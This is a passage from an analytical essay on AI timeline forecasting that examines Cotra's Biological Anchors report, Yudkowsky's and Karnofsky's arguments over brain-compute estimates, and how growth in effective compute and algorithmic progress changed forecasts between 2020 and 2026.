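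If both uncertainties follow bell curves and are linked in a straight line, her estimate for the machine should change by *r* × (machine's standard deviation ÷ brain's standard deviation) for each order of magnitude of change in the brain figure. Squaring this slope and multiplying by the brain's variance gives the part of the machine's variance that the brain figure explains, which is *r*² of the total. So:

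remaining variance = (1 − *r*²) × original variance

The table assumes that the forecaster starts with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude for the machine and 2 for the brain, and then learns the brain's compute exactly.

| Correlation | Variance removed | Remaining standard deviation | Effect of a brain figure 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.9 | Machine needs 4 times more |
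| 0.5 | 25% | 2.6 | Machine needs about 30 times more |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.1 | Machine needs about 125 times more |

Yudkowsky thinks there should not be "much internal correlation" between the brain's compute and a machine's, which would put him near the top of the table. Someone who multiplies the human brain's compute by a fixed ratio assumes that if the brain figure is 100 times higher, the machine's requirement is too. With these standard deviations, that implies a correlation of about 0.67.

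An uncertain estimate of the brain's compute removes a share of the variance in the machine's requirement equal to *r*² times the estimate's update weight. Suppose the estimate's error and the forecaster's prior uncertainty about the brain's compute both have a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, so the weight is 0.5. The estimate then removes about 25% of the variance if the correlation is 0.7, but only 2% if it is 0.2. A perfect estimate would double either figure. The higher correlation removes about 12 times as much variance as the lower one, so in this example the brain's relevance matters much more than the precision of the estimate.

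Even a high correlation would not show how large the gap is. If machines always needed 1,000 times less computation than brains, the correlation would be 1, but a forecaster who assumed they needed the same amount would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Shor's study provides evidence about the gap on one task, but a correlation can't be calculated from a single pair of numbers.

### What could fix the correlation

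Researchers could estimate a correlation by checking whether tasks that require more computation from brains also require more from machines, but they would need many tasks. If ten tasks gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, which includes both Yudkowsky's position and his opponents'. The same correlation from 50 tasks would give an interval from about 0.26 to 0.68.

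The result would also depend on the choice of tasks, since the gap between brains and computers is far larger for adding numbers than for sorting pictures. To decide which kind of task is a better guide to transformative work, we need some idea of why brains and machines should use similar amounts of compute.

Philosophers have studied this problem in arguments from analogy. Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives an example of why counting similarities does not work. The relation "is the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be silly to expect lines of the same length to do so, because nothing connects the logical structure to the grouping.

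Bartha requires a real connection between the features that two things share and the further feature inferred from them. The connection is often causal, but a strong statistical association may be enough. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour and its ability to melt metals. He suggested that metal points would also attract lightning, although he knew of no cause linking this to the other properties, and proposed an experiment to test it. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no formal rule covers every analogy, so the case for a connection has to come from facts about brains and machines.

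Here the inference is that a brain and a machine that perform a task equally well need similar amounts of computation. Performance and computation might be connected because any system needs a certain amount of computation to do the task, or because AI designs imitate brains. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply pointed out that AI researchers borrow from what they know about brains, so their designs are not independent of evolution's. Performance is less closely connected to energy use. A better chip lets the same program give the same answers on less power, while giving the program less computation usually makes its answers worse.

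Neither connection holds for arithmetic. Adding two numbers takes very little computation, and a person is slow at it because neurons are poorly suited to exact calculation. A connection is more plausible for vision, where both brains and programs pass an image through large networks that have learned from many examples. The correlation should therefore be higher if developers build transformative AI from large trained networks than if they find a more direct method. Yudkowsky expected a different method unless general AI came soon. Karnofsky noted that neural networks had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs and thought it was wrong to be confident that something else would dominate by 2040.

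### Upper bound or lower bound

Even with a low correlation, the brain might set a limit on what a machine needs. The brain's compute is enough for general intelligence, so a developer who knew perfectly how to design a mind would need no more compute than the brain uses. But the first developers to succeed will not have that knowledge and may need far more.

Yudkowsky is confident that the minimum is well below brain compute. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does at the speed of perception can take at most about 100 sequential steps. A computer chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second. A sequential machine can simulate a parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks must require more operations from a brain than from a well-designed program. Existing programs do not necessarily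 benefit from this. Lee's image classifier has only twelve layers, so it also does most of its work in parallel.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that evolution rarely produces near-perfect designs, especially for abilities as recent as general intelligence. He says, for example, that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. The blogger Jacob Cannell disputed this, claiming that the brain is close to the best a practical 10-watt computer could be.

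This matters for forecasts if brains also use close to the fewest operations possible. Brain compute would then be almost a lower bound on what any machine needs, as well as an upper bound on the minimum, which would make it a much better guide to machines.

Most of the dispute, however, was about energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) cites Cannell's estimate that the brain's way of multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs at least 6,000 electronvolts, a very small unit of energy. A digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts in principle, nearly 20,000 times less. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which lose energy every time they erase information, as both chips and brains do, and accepted that he should have made this clearer. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky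 asked how the brain could be near any such limit when each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules. Cannell answered that the synapse also stores a value, multiplies by it and adjusts it, which takes more energy than passing on a single bit.

None of this shows how many operations a task needs. Cannell also argued that the brain's software is efficient, partly because evolution had refined its learning methods for as long as its hardware. But he called this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy, and relied on the success of his earlier predictions about AI. That is too little evidence to treat the brain's compute as a lower bound on what a machine needs.

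High energy use would not hold machines back much either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the same comments that a machine with human-level performance and 1,000 times a brain's power consumption would still cost less per hour in electricity than the local minimum wage. That much power is about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The evolution anchor

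The evolution anchor, Cotra's estimate of about 10⁴¹ FLOP for all ancestral nervous systems, may put an upper limit on the compute needed to find the right design. It is the clearest case of an estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

Yudkowsky remembers a similar estimate of about 10⁴³ from around 2006, and says he dismissed it at the time as absurdly large. He didn't know that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks today, would require less computation. But he thought the estimate was predictably too high, because repeating evolution is what someone might do with unlimited computation and no idea how to design a mind. Researchers may find better methods and rarely forget the ones they have, so the computation required by the most efficient known method tends to fall.

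Gradient descent shows how much computation can be saved. Natural selection gets little more from each life than a number of surviving offspring, while gradient descent calculates how to adjust every value in a network after each batch of examples. Yudkowsky put the saving at about ten orders of magnitude. He suggested that people who insist on using biology could take a range from one brain's computation up to all of evolution's, and he expected the real requirement to keep moving down it. But he doubted that anyone could predict when it would move, and he did not use the range for his own forecasts. In Bio Anchors, the three neural network anchors lie between four and nine orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

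*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* accepts that evolution's total computation, put at 10⁴¹ FLOP, can be challenged as a median estimate of what engineers would need. That median would imply a 50% chance that engineers, with all their knowledge, would need more computation than evolution did. But Karnofsky did not see how the total could be irrelevant, since he thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution. If he is right, a forecaster can be fairly sure that 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough, however different the two processes are.

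The bound is less secure for two reasons. The anchor includes only the computation in animals' nervous systems, but a developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate their bodies and surroundings. Intelligence may also have evolved by luck. It had to evolve here for anyone to do this calculation, so our own history cannot show how often the same amount of computation would fail to produce it.

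In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow the estimate from above. They spent about ten hours a week on it for two months in 2023 and describe the published version as an unpolished draft. They first hoped to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment, an issue the forecaster Nuño Sempere had raised, but made little progress.

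Ahuja and Schmidt instead extended a method that converts the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. An earlier version assumed that living things compute as efficiently as physics allows. They substituted the efficiency of a human brain, which gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and that of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They considered both generous, since most organisms convert energy into computation less efficiently than people do. The bounds are four to six orders of magnitude lower than the earlier version's and somewhat below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

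A rough check suggests that these figures are less reliable than they look. If 20 watts supports 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all the sunlight that strikes the Earth could power 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP in about 200 years, and animals have had neurons for hundreds of millions of years. The bound can hold only if less than a millionth of the sunlight went into computation. That is possible because plants capture only about a thousandth of the light and animals use a fraction of that. But the bound then depends on an estimate of the share, which could easily be wrong by more than the factor of five between Cotra's figure and the lower of the two bounds.

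### Bounding dates without pinpointing them

Karnofsky uses Bio Anchors mainly to set limits on what a reasonable person could believe about dates. He contrasts it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Bio Anchors omits some that will almost certainly matter, such as whether developers can find suitable training data. He does not expect anyone to build transformative AI in the way it describes, by training one enormous model through trial and error on very long tasks. What he takes from it is roughly when that crude method would become affordable. In 2021 he gave these probabilities that transformative AI would exist by three dates:

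| By | His probability | Range he could sympathise with | What Bio Anchors implies about computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough in some plausible scenarios |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Enough to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | Enough to repeat all the computation in the history of animals |

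Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would take that to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a remarkable claim needed strong evidence.

The ranges are so wide that someone at the top of each one would have a median date of 2036, while someone at the bottom would think transformative AI unlikely to arrive this century. They rule out confidence in either direction more than particular dates. The computation argument supports only the lower ends. It is a reason to think that transformative AI is at least fairly likely by 2060, but not a reason to think that it won't arrive much sooner by a method that needs less computation. Karnofsky bases the upper ends on the difficulty of forecasting and the lack of strong arguments for an early date. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he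 said that Bio Anchors should not change the mind of anyone who expects transformative AI soon for other reasons.

Cotra made a similar argument in Bio Anchors. By the time developers can afford one method that works, someone will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. This would make her model's probabilities too low, but missing data or slow testing could delay developers even if they had enough computation. She expected the model to overstate the probability of transformative AI by years as early as 2025 and understate it by years as late as 2075, and she treated its results as a rough central estimate.

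Yudkowsky argued that a calculation can set an upper limit on the computation needed only if the method it assumes can work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. More computation would then not help, as with the chess programs of 1995. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky agreed that this exact design would probably not be enough, but he thought that something fairly close to it was a strong candidate, especially with decades to improve it.

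Some hypothetical numbers illustrate the size of this disagreement. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a method like today's would work with the computation affordable by 2060, and an 80% chance that developers will have solved the other problems by then. The probability of transformative AI by 2060 is then at least 64%, about what Karnofsky would normally mean by mild surprise. If the chance that the method works is only 30%, the minimum falls to 24%. Other methods could make the true probability much higher, so Yudkowsky could reject the calculation and still expect general AI well before 2050.

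His position was not fully consistent at first, because he called Cotra's estimate both irrelevant and predictably too high. He had his imaginary Open Philanthropy point out that an irrelevant number can't be known to be too high. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He held that the biological calculation by itself reveals very little about when general AI will arrive. He concluded from his own view of AI that Cotra's dates were too late, and did not claim that the brain supplied any evidence for this.

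## From orders of magnitude to years, and how the forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late, and many forecasters now agree with him. Her estimate of the brain's computation may not have caused the error, because converting an amount of computation into a date also requires an assumption about how fast developers will gain computation.

### Converting computation into years

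Developers can use more FLOP, by spending more or buying cheaper chips, and they can find algorithms that achieve more with each FLOP. Forecasters multiply these two gains and call the result effective compute. If a training run uses 100 times more FLOP than the largest run of 2020, and algorithms have become ten times more efficient since then, effective compute has grown 1,000-fold. Tom Davidson used this measure in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy that extends Bio Anchors. He assumed that some fixed amount of computation would have been enough to train general AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, so developers get closer to that amount as effective compute grows.

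If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the time needed depends on how many orders of magnitude remain:

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 3.6 as the yearly growth factor that forecasters expected and 10.7 as the one that followed. Dividing the orders of magnitude by the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor gives the number of years they take. Three orders of magnitude therefore take about 5.4 years at the expected rate and about 2.9 years at the actual rate. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train, to general AI at about twelve orders of magnitude.

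| Growth in effective compute per year | Years for three orders of magnitude | Year in which growth from 2020 reaches twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 7.5 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 5.4 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 2.9 | 2032 |

Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5 times a year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 1.32, and higher spending contributes 1.41. The first row therefore comes very close to her median of 2052. The match is partly luck, because she expected spending to grow faster than 1.41 times a year before 2025 and much more slowly once it reached a ceiling.

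If the target is off by two orders of magnitude, the date shifts by about five years at the slowest of these rates and by two years at the fastest. Switching from the slowest rate to the fastest shifts the date by 18 years.

### Why the bee result moved the date by 15 years

By this arithmetic, Shor's factor of 1,000 should have moved Cotra's median by about seven and a half years, but the median moved about twice that far. One reason is that Shor's figure for a transformative model was 10,000 times lower than Cotra's, rather than 1,000 times.

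Reducing the compute needed to run a model reduces its training compute by a larger factor. A model that takes less computation to run has fewer adjustable values, so it needs fewer training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows with the number of values to the power 0.8. Training compute is roughly the computation per example multiplied by the number of examples, so it grows with running compute to the power 1.8. Dividing running compute by 10⁴ therefore divides training compute by 10⁷·², or about 16 million.

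Only the three neural network anchors fall by the full 7.2 orders of magnitude. The genome anchor has a fixed number of adjustable values, so it falls by four. The lifetime and evolution anchors do not depend on model size, so they do not change. The combined median should therefore fall by less than 7.2 orders of magnitude.

Effective compute in the model also grows more slowly over time. Cotra expected a training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and doubling that every two years reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, and effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Between 2035 and 2050, effective compute grows by about 4.8 orders of magnitude, so Shor's figure lowered the median requirement by roughly that much. If effective compute had grown at a steady 2.5 times a year, the same reduction would have brought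 the forecast forward by 12 years instead of 15.

The recounted ratio of 40 lowers the estimate for a transformative model by 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of four. If the median requirement shrinks in proportion, the date moves to about 2040 instead of 2035.

Both shifts depend on the slow growth rate Cotra assumed. At 10.7 times a year, growth of 4.8 orders of magnitude takes less than five years, so even Shor's original result at full weight would hardly change a forecast already in the early 2030s. Faster growth also reduces the effect of an error in the brain estimate. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the training requirement for a neural network anchor is wrong by a factor of about 4,000, which equals nine years of growth at 2.5 times a year or three and a half at 10.7.

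But such fast growth may not last. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, calculated that on recent trends each leading developer would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by about 2030. He expected growth in physical computation to slow from about 4 times a year to 2.5. If total growth fell back to 2.5 times a year, each missing order of magnitude would again take two and a half years. The brain figure therefore matters a good deal only if the target is too high to reach before growth slows.

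### Moravec's allowance for error

Moravec relied on the same conversion in 1988. His book *Mind Children* extrapolated graphs of the speed of single chips and of the fastest supercomputers, and has several chapters on whether the growth would stop. He based his figure of 10¹³ operations per second for the brain on the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood in most detail. In a conversation invented by Yudkowsky, a fictional Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date of 2010 by only about seven years. That implies growth by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

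His hardware forecast was, if anything, too cautious. In Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reach 10¹³ operations per second in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, and a supercomputer first reached 10¹⁵ in 2008. That was fast enough even if Moravec's brain figure was 100 times too low. By 2020 Fugaku had passed 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range, but human-level AI still required more than a fast computer.

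Seven years was a fair allowance for errors in the two quantities Moravec used, but it did not cover one he left out, the computation needed to find the right program. Such an allowance can show that a date barely depends on the numbers in a calculation, but the date may still depend heavily on something the calculation omits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in the following two decades, estimating that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed around 2020. He expected AI to reach the human level by 2029, which left some years for software, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

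### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Cotra did include training, but her forecast has so far failed for a different reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions, and Davidson's similar ones, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Both were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they left out the length of training runs, which has increased. With longer runs included, physical computation grew about 3.6-fold a year.

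Cotra was much further off on algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch estimated 200%. At Epoch's rate, the computation needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months, instead of every two to three years.

Alexander's totals use 3.6 both as Epoch's figure for annual growth in physical computation and as the annual growth in effective compute that he says Cotra and Davidson expected. The second use looks like a mistake. Growth of 3.6 times a year would have covered his twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, a decade before Cotra's median, and Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall if forecasters expected 3.6, but for less than 60% if they expected 2.5. Physical computation, which also grew faster than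 expected, accounts for the rest.

The 30% was well below the evidence Cotra cited. Her main source, the study of image classifiers, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. It also reported that the running time of programs for solving a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. An older study of six fields found halving times from 13 to 36 months.

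Cotra adopted a slower rate for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Both reasons were sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate, and it accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 30% and 200%. The rest comes from basing the estimate on image classifiers, because algorithms for the hardest tasks had much more room to improve.

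Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The early critique *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that she had put most of her effort into the distribution for training compute, and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. That distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, while her growth assumptions are single values. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made the model overconfident.

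The simple calculation with twelve orders of magnitude shows the effect of his objection. A forecaster unsure whether effective compute will grow 2.5-fold or 10.7-fold a year has to allow for any date between 2032 and 2050, even if she knows the target exactly. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's distribution had its tenth percentile at 2031, so she gave less than a 10% chance to earlier dates that many people now consider likely. Most of the error came from parts of her forecast other than the brain estimate, though the wide distribution for that estimate made the forecast look suitably uncertain.

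Epoch's 200% is uncertain. Computation is easy to count, but measuring the efficiency of algorithms requires judging when two models are equally good. Crox notes that some gains may apply only to one kind of model, or only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, works better than older designs in large models but worse in small ones. Crox therefore assumed in his most conservative scenario that efficiency grows by 50% a year.

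### What Crox changed in Davidson's model

Davidson's model starts from Bio Anchors and adds the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that this addition alone moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, and that the model gives about 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method works when the growth rates are right.

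Crox made two changes, however, and only one of them concerned growth. The other was to the target. Davidson had assumed that AI able to do all economic work would need about 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox replaced this with 2 × 10³², which is 5,000 times lower. He gives the date of full automation after each change:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
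| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower target | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

His overall estimate of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. Only the earliest scenario assumes that recent growth continues without slowing. With Epoch's growth rates alone, the model gives a date four years later than the one that impressed Alexander.

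Crox derived the lower target from the AI systems of late 2024, not from a new estimate of the brain. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and guessed that they could do 2.5% of the work in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, of which a little over five remained. The result still depends slightly on biology, because one of the seven considerations behind Davidson's estimate was how animal behaviour changes with brain size. But it depends mostly on the 2.5%, which Crox admitted was hard to support with evidence. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

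This weakens the case that Bio Anchors was right except for one parameter. A forecaster who replaces both the growth rates and the target keeps the model's structure, in which computation grows until it reaches some threshold, but discards most of what came from the comparison with the brain.

### Do the anchors matter?

In further defence of the anchors, Alexander argues that the high and low ones roughly cancel out, so the results barely change if a forecaster keeps only the most plausible anchor, a model like the human brain that needs feedback over hours or days. He adds that the differences between anchors are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude that developers have to cover.

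The cancellation stabilizes the central date more than the tails. Dropping the low anchors removes some of the chance of very early dates. Dropping the evolution anchor, along with the probability reserved for even higher requirements, removes much of the chance that developers still fall short in 2100. Open Philanthropy was most interested in the early tail.

The growth rate explains the rest of his point. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors have medians of 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude apart. Developers would need more than 12 years to get from one to the other if growth were 2.5 times a year, but less than five years if it were 10.7 times a year.

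Alexander also tries to test the horizons against measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When he wrote, the best systems could do tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. METR (May 2026) later put one model at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Alexander concludes that the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, is wrong because systems have passed that length without becoming transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost at once. If such training produces a system that can do tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

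A rebuttal of Alexander's review, posted on LessWrong in 2026, argues that the anchors discredit the whole exercise. Its author accepts that rough estimates can work, because if someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. The author then tries to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States this way and gets a tenth of the true number. The method works when the quantities are familiar and the errors small, but it fails if one input has no connection to the real answer.

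The author sees the evolution anchor as a sign of such a failure. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each doing as much computation as one nematode. The author sees no reason why the thinking of individual worms should indicate how much computation it takes to design a human mind. Because Cotra's method produced this hypothesis, the author also distrusts the others it produced, even though the strange ones cancel out.

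This is a fair reply to the claim that cancellation vindicates the model. It is less damaging to the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because counting too many worms only raises the limit. The error that Alexander found was in an ordinary input with a published study behind it. Assuming that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year when the truth is 3.0 is an error of a factor of 2.3, only slightly more than the rebuttal's rule allows. But rough estimates are much riskier when one of the inputs is a growth rate, because the error compounds. After ten years, this one makes the forecast wrong by a factor of about 4,000.

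The rebuttal's other main argument is that AI has recently improved through the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had predicted would upset the calculation. Since 2024 developers have gained a great deal by letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses more computation each time the model runs. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, although earlier steps in the series had each been about a hundredfold. Alexander considers the change interesting but too small to show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter who sided with him thought the method had provided about two years of progress almost free, but that using it much further soon costs more than hiring people.

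If the commenter is right, the gain was worth about two orders of magnitude at recent growth rates. That is as large as the uncertainty in the brain estimate, and Cotra's model has no term for it. But it is far smaller than the change we would expect if Yudkowsky were right that computation is a poor guide. Most progress between 2020 and 2026 still came from more computation and steadily improving algorithms, so the record so far supports Cotra on this point.

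Another commenter on the rebuttal questioned whether anyone should publish numbers like these. In 2015 he had to forecast how much carbon fibre carmakers would buy in 2025, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. He left the number out of his report and described the possible paths instead. That was sensible for a market size, because a manufacturer cannot plan when sales could be $10 million or $10 billion. At the growth rates above, the same spread in the requirement moves the forecast date by three to eight years, which is precise enough to be useful if the growth rate is right.

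### A lifetime of thought and a training run

We can compare the computation a brain does over a lifetime with the computation used to train a model without assuming a growth rate. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s does between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP by age 30. Developers have now trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 30 years of a human brain |
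|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10²³ | Ten times the lowest estimate |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times the middle estimate |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Five times the highest estimate |

The figure for PaLM, a language model from Google, comes from Epoch AI's outline of Bio Anchors, and the one for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a later Epoch estimate. Grok 4's total is larger than the brain's throughout Carlsmith's range. An error of a factor of 100 in the brain figure, in either direction, would make it between five and 50,000 times larger. If the brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is outside that range, it would use 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 years, twice Grok 4's total.

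People learn to do almost every job with no more computation than xAI used to train Grok 4, though they start with what evolution gave them. Grok 4 has not changed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. So a brain's lifetime computation was not enough to produce transformative AI with the methods of 2025, at least in the way xAI used it. This contradicts the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, that a machine needs only as much computation as a person uses while growing up.

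Cotra set her median for the anchor at 10²⁸ FLOP, about four orders of magnitude above the 10²⁴ that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs by age 32. She raised it because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. The unadjusted figure would also have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used enough computation for transformative AI, when it plainly had not.

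Grok 4 used a twentieth of 10²⁸ FLOP, the anchor's median. But Cotra's figure assumes the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to adjust for five years of algorithmic improvement. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the adjustment is a factor of about 240, and Grok 4's effective compute is about 10²⁹ FLOP, 12 times the median. If they improved by only 30% a year, the factor is less than four and Grok 4 is still five times short. Whether any model has passed the anchor therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which also made the forecast inaccurate.

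Passing it would change little in Bio Anchors as a whole. If developers have tried half of the lifetime anchor's distribution without success, its weight falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and the difference goes to anchors with higher requirements. The neural network anchors, which had most of the weight, start at 10³² FLOP. No training run has come within two orders of magnitude of that, so the comparison with Grok 4 provides almost no evidence about them.

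### Present forecasts and an unfinished record

Alexander describes current opinion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That range reflects people who follow AI forecasting closely, and others expect a much longer wait. Erdil (2025) reports in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything within two or three years, while economists such as William Nordhaus think it may take more than a century. Erdil's own median was about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

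| Forecast | What it dates | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Enough computation for a transformative model | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Crox, 2025 | AI that can do all economic tasks | 2030 |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | About 2045 |

These are different events. AI that could do all remote work might appear some years before the economy grows ten times faster, because factories and laboratories take time to build. Still, the shift from 2052 to the 2030s or 2040s is too large, and appears in too many of the forecasts, for differences in definition to explain most of it. But four of the five dates come from people who started from Bio Anchors or know it well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

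When Alexander writes that Cotra's conclusion was about 20 years too late, he is comparing her forecast with current forecasts, since transformative AI has not arrived. She gave it a probability of about 8% before 2030, so its absence in 2026 is what she predicted. The rebuttal's conclusion that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong also relies on current forecasts. Yudkowsky had an advantage in that comparison because he gave no detailed distribution that anyone could score.

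Only the forecasts about the supply of computation can be checked so far. Cotra correctly predicted that spending would rise steeply, but algorithmic progress, which she expected to be slow, was fast. Nobody has yet observed how much effective compute transformative AI requires, which is the only quantity in the model that the brain estimate was supposed to provide.

Future observations could test that part. Effective compute, starting from about 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2025 and growing 10.7-fold a year, would pass the median of the short-horizon anchor in mid-2028, the medium-horizon one in late 2030 and the long-horizon one in early 2033. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, that would suggest all three medians were too high. If growth continued at that rate and nothing transformative had appeared by 2040, either transformative AI would require far more compute than a brain-sized model, or something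 other than compute would be holding developers back.

An arrival around 2030 would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both Bio Anchors with corrected growth rates and Yudkowsky's view that general AI would come well before 2050 for reasons unrelated to the brain. Crox reached 2030 with a target based mainly on what existing systems could do, so a forecaster could have predicted that date using hardly any biological evidence.
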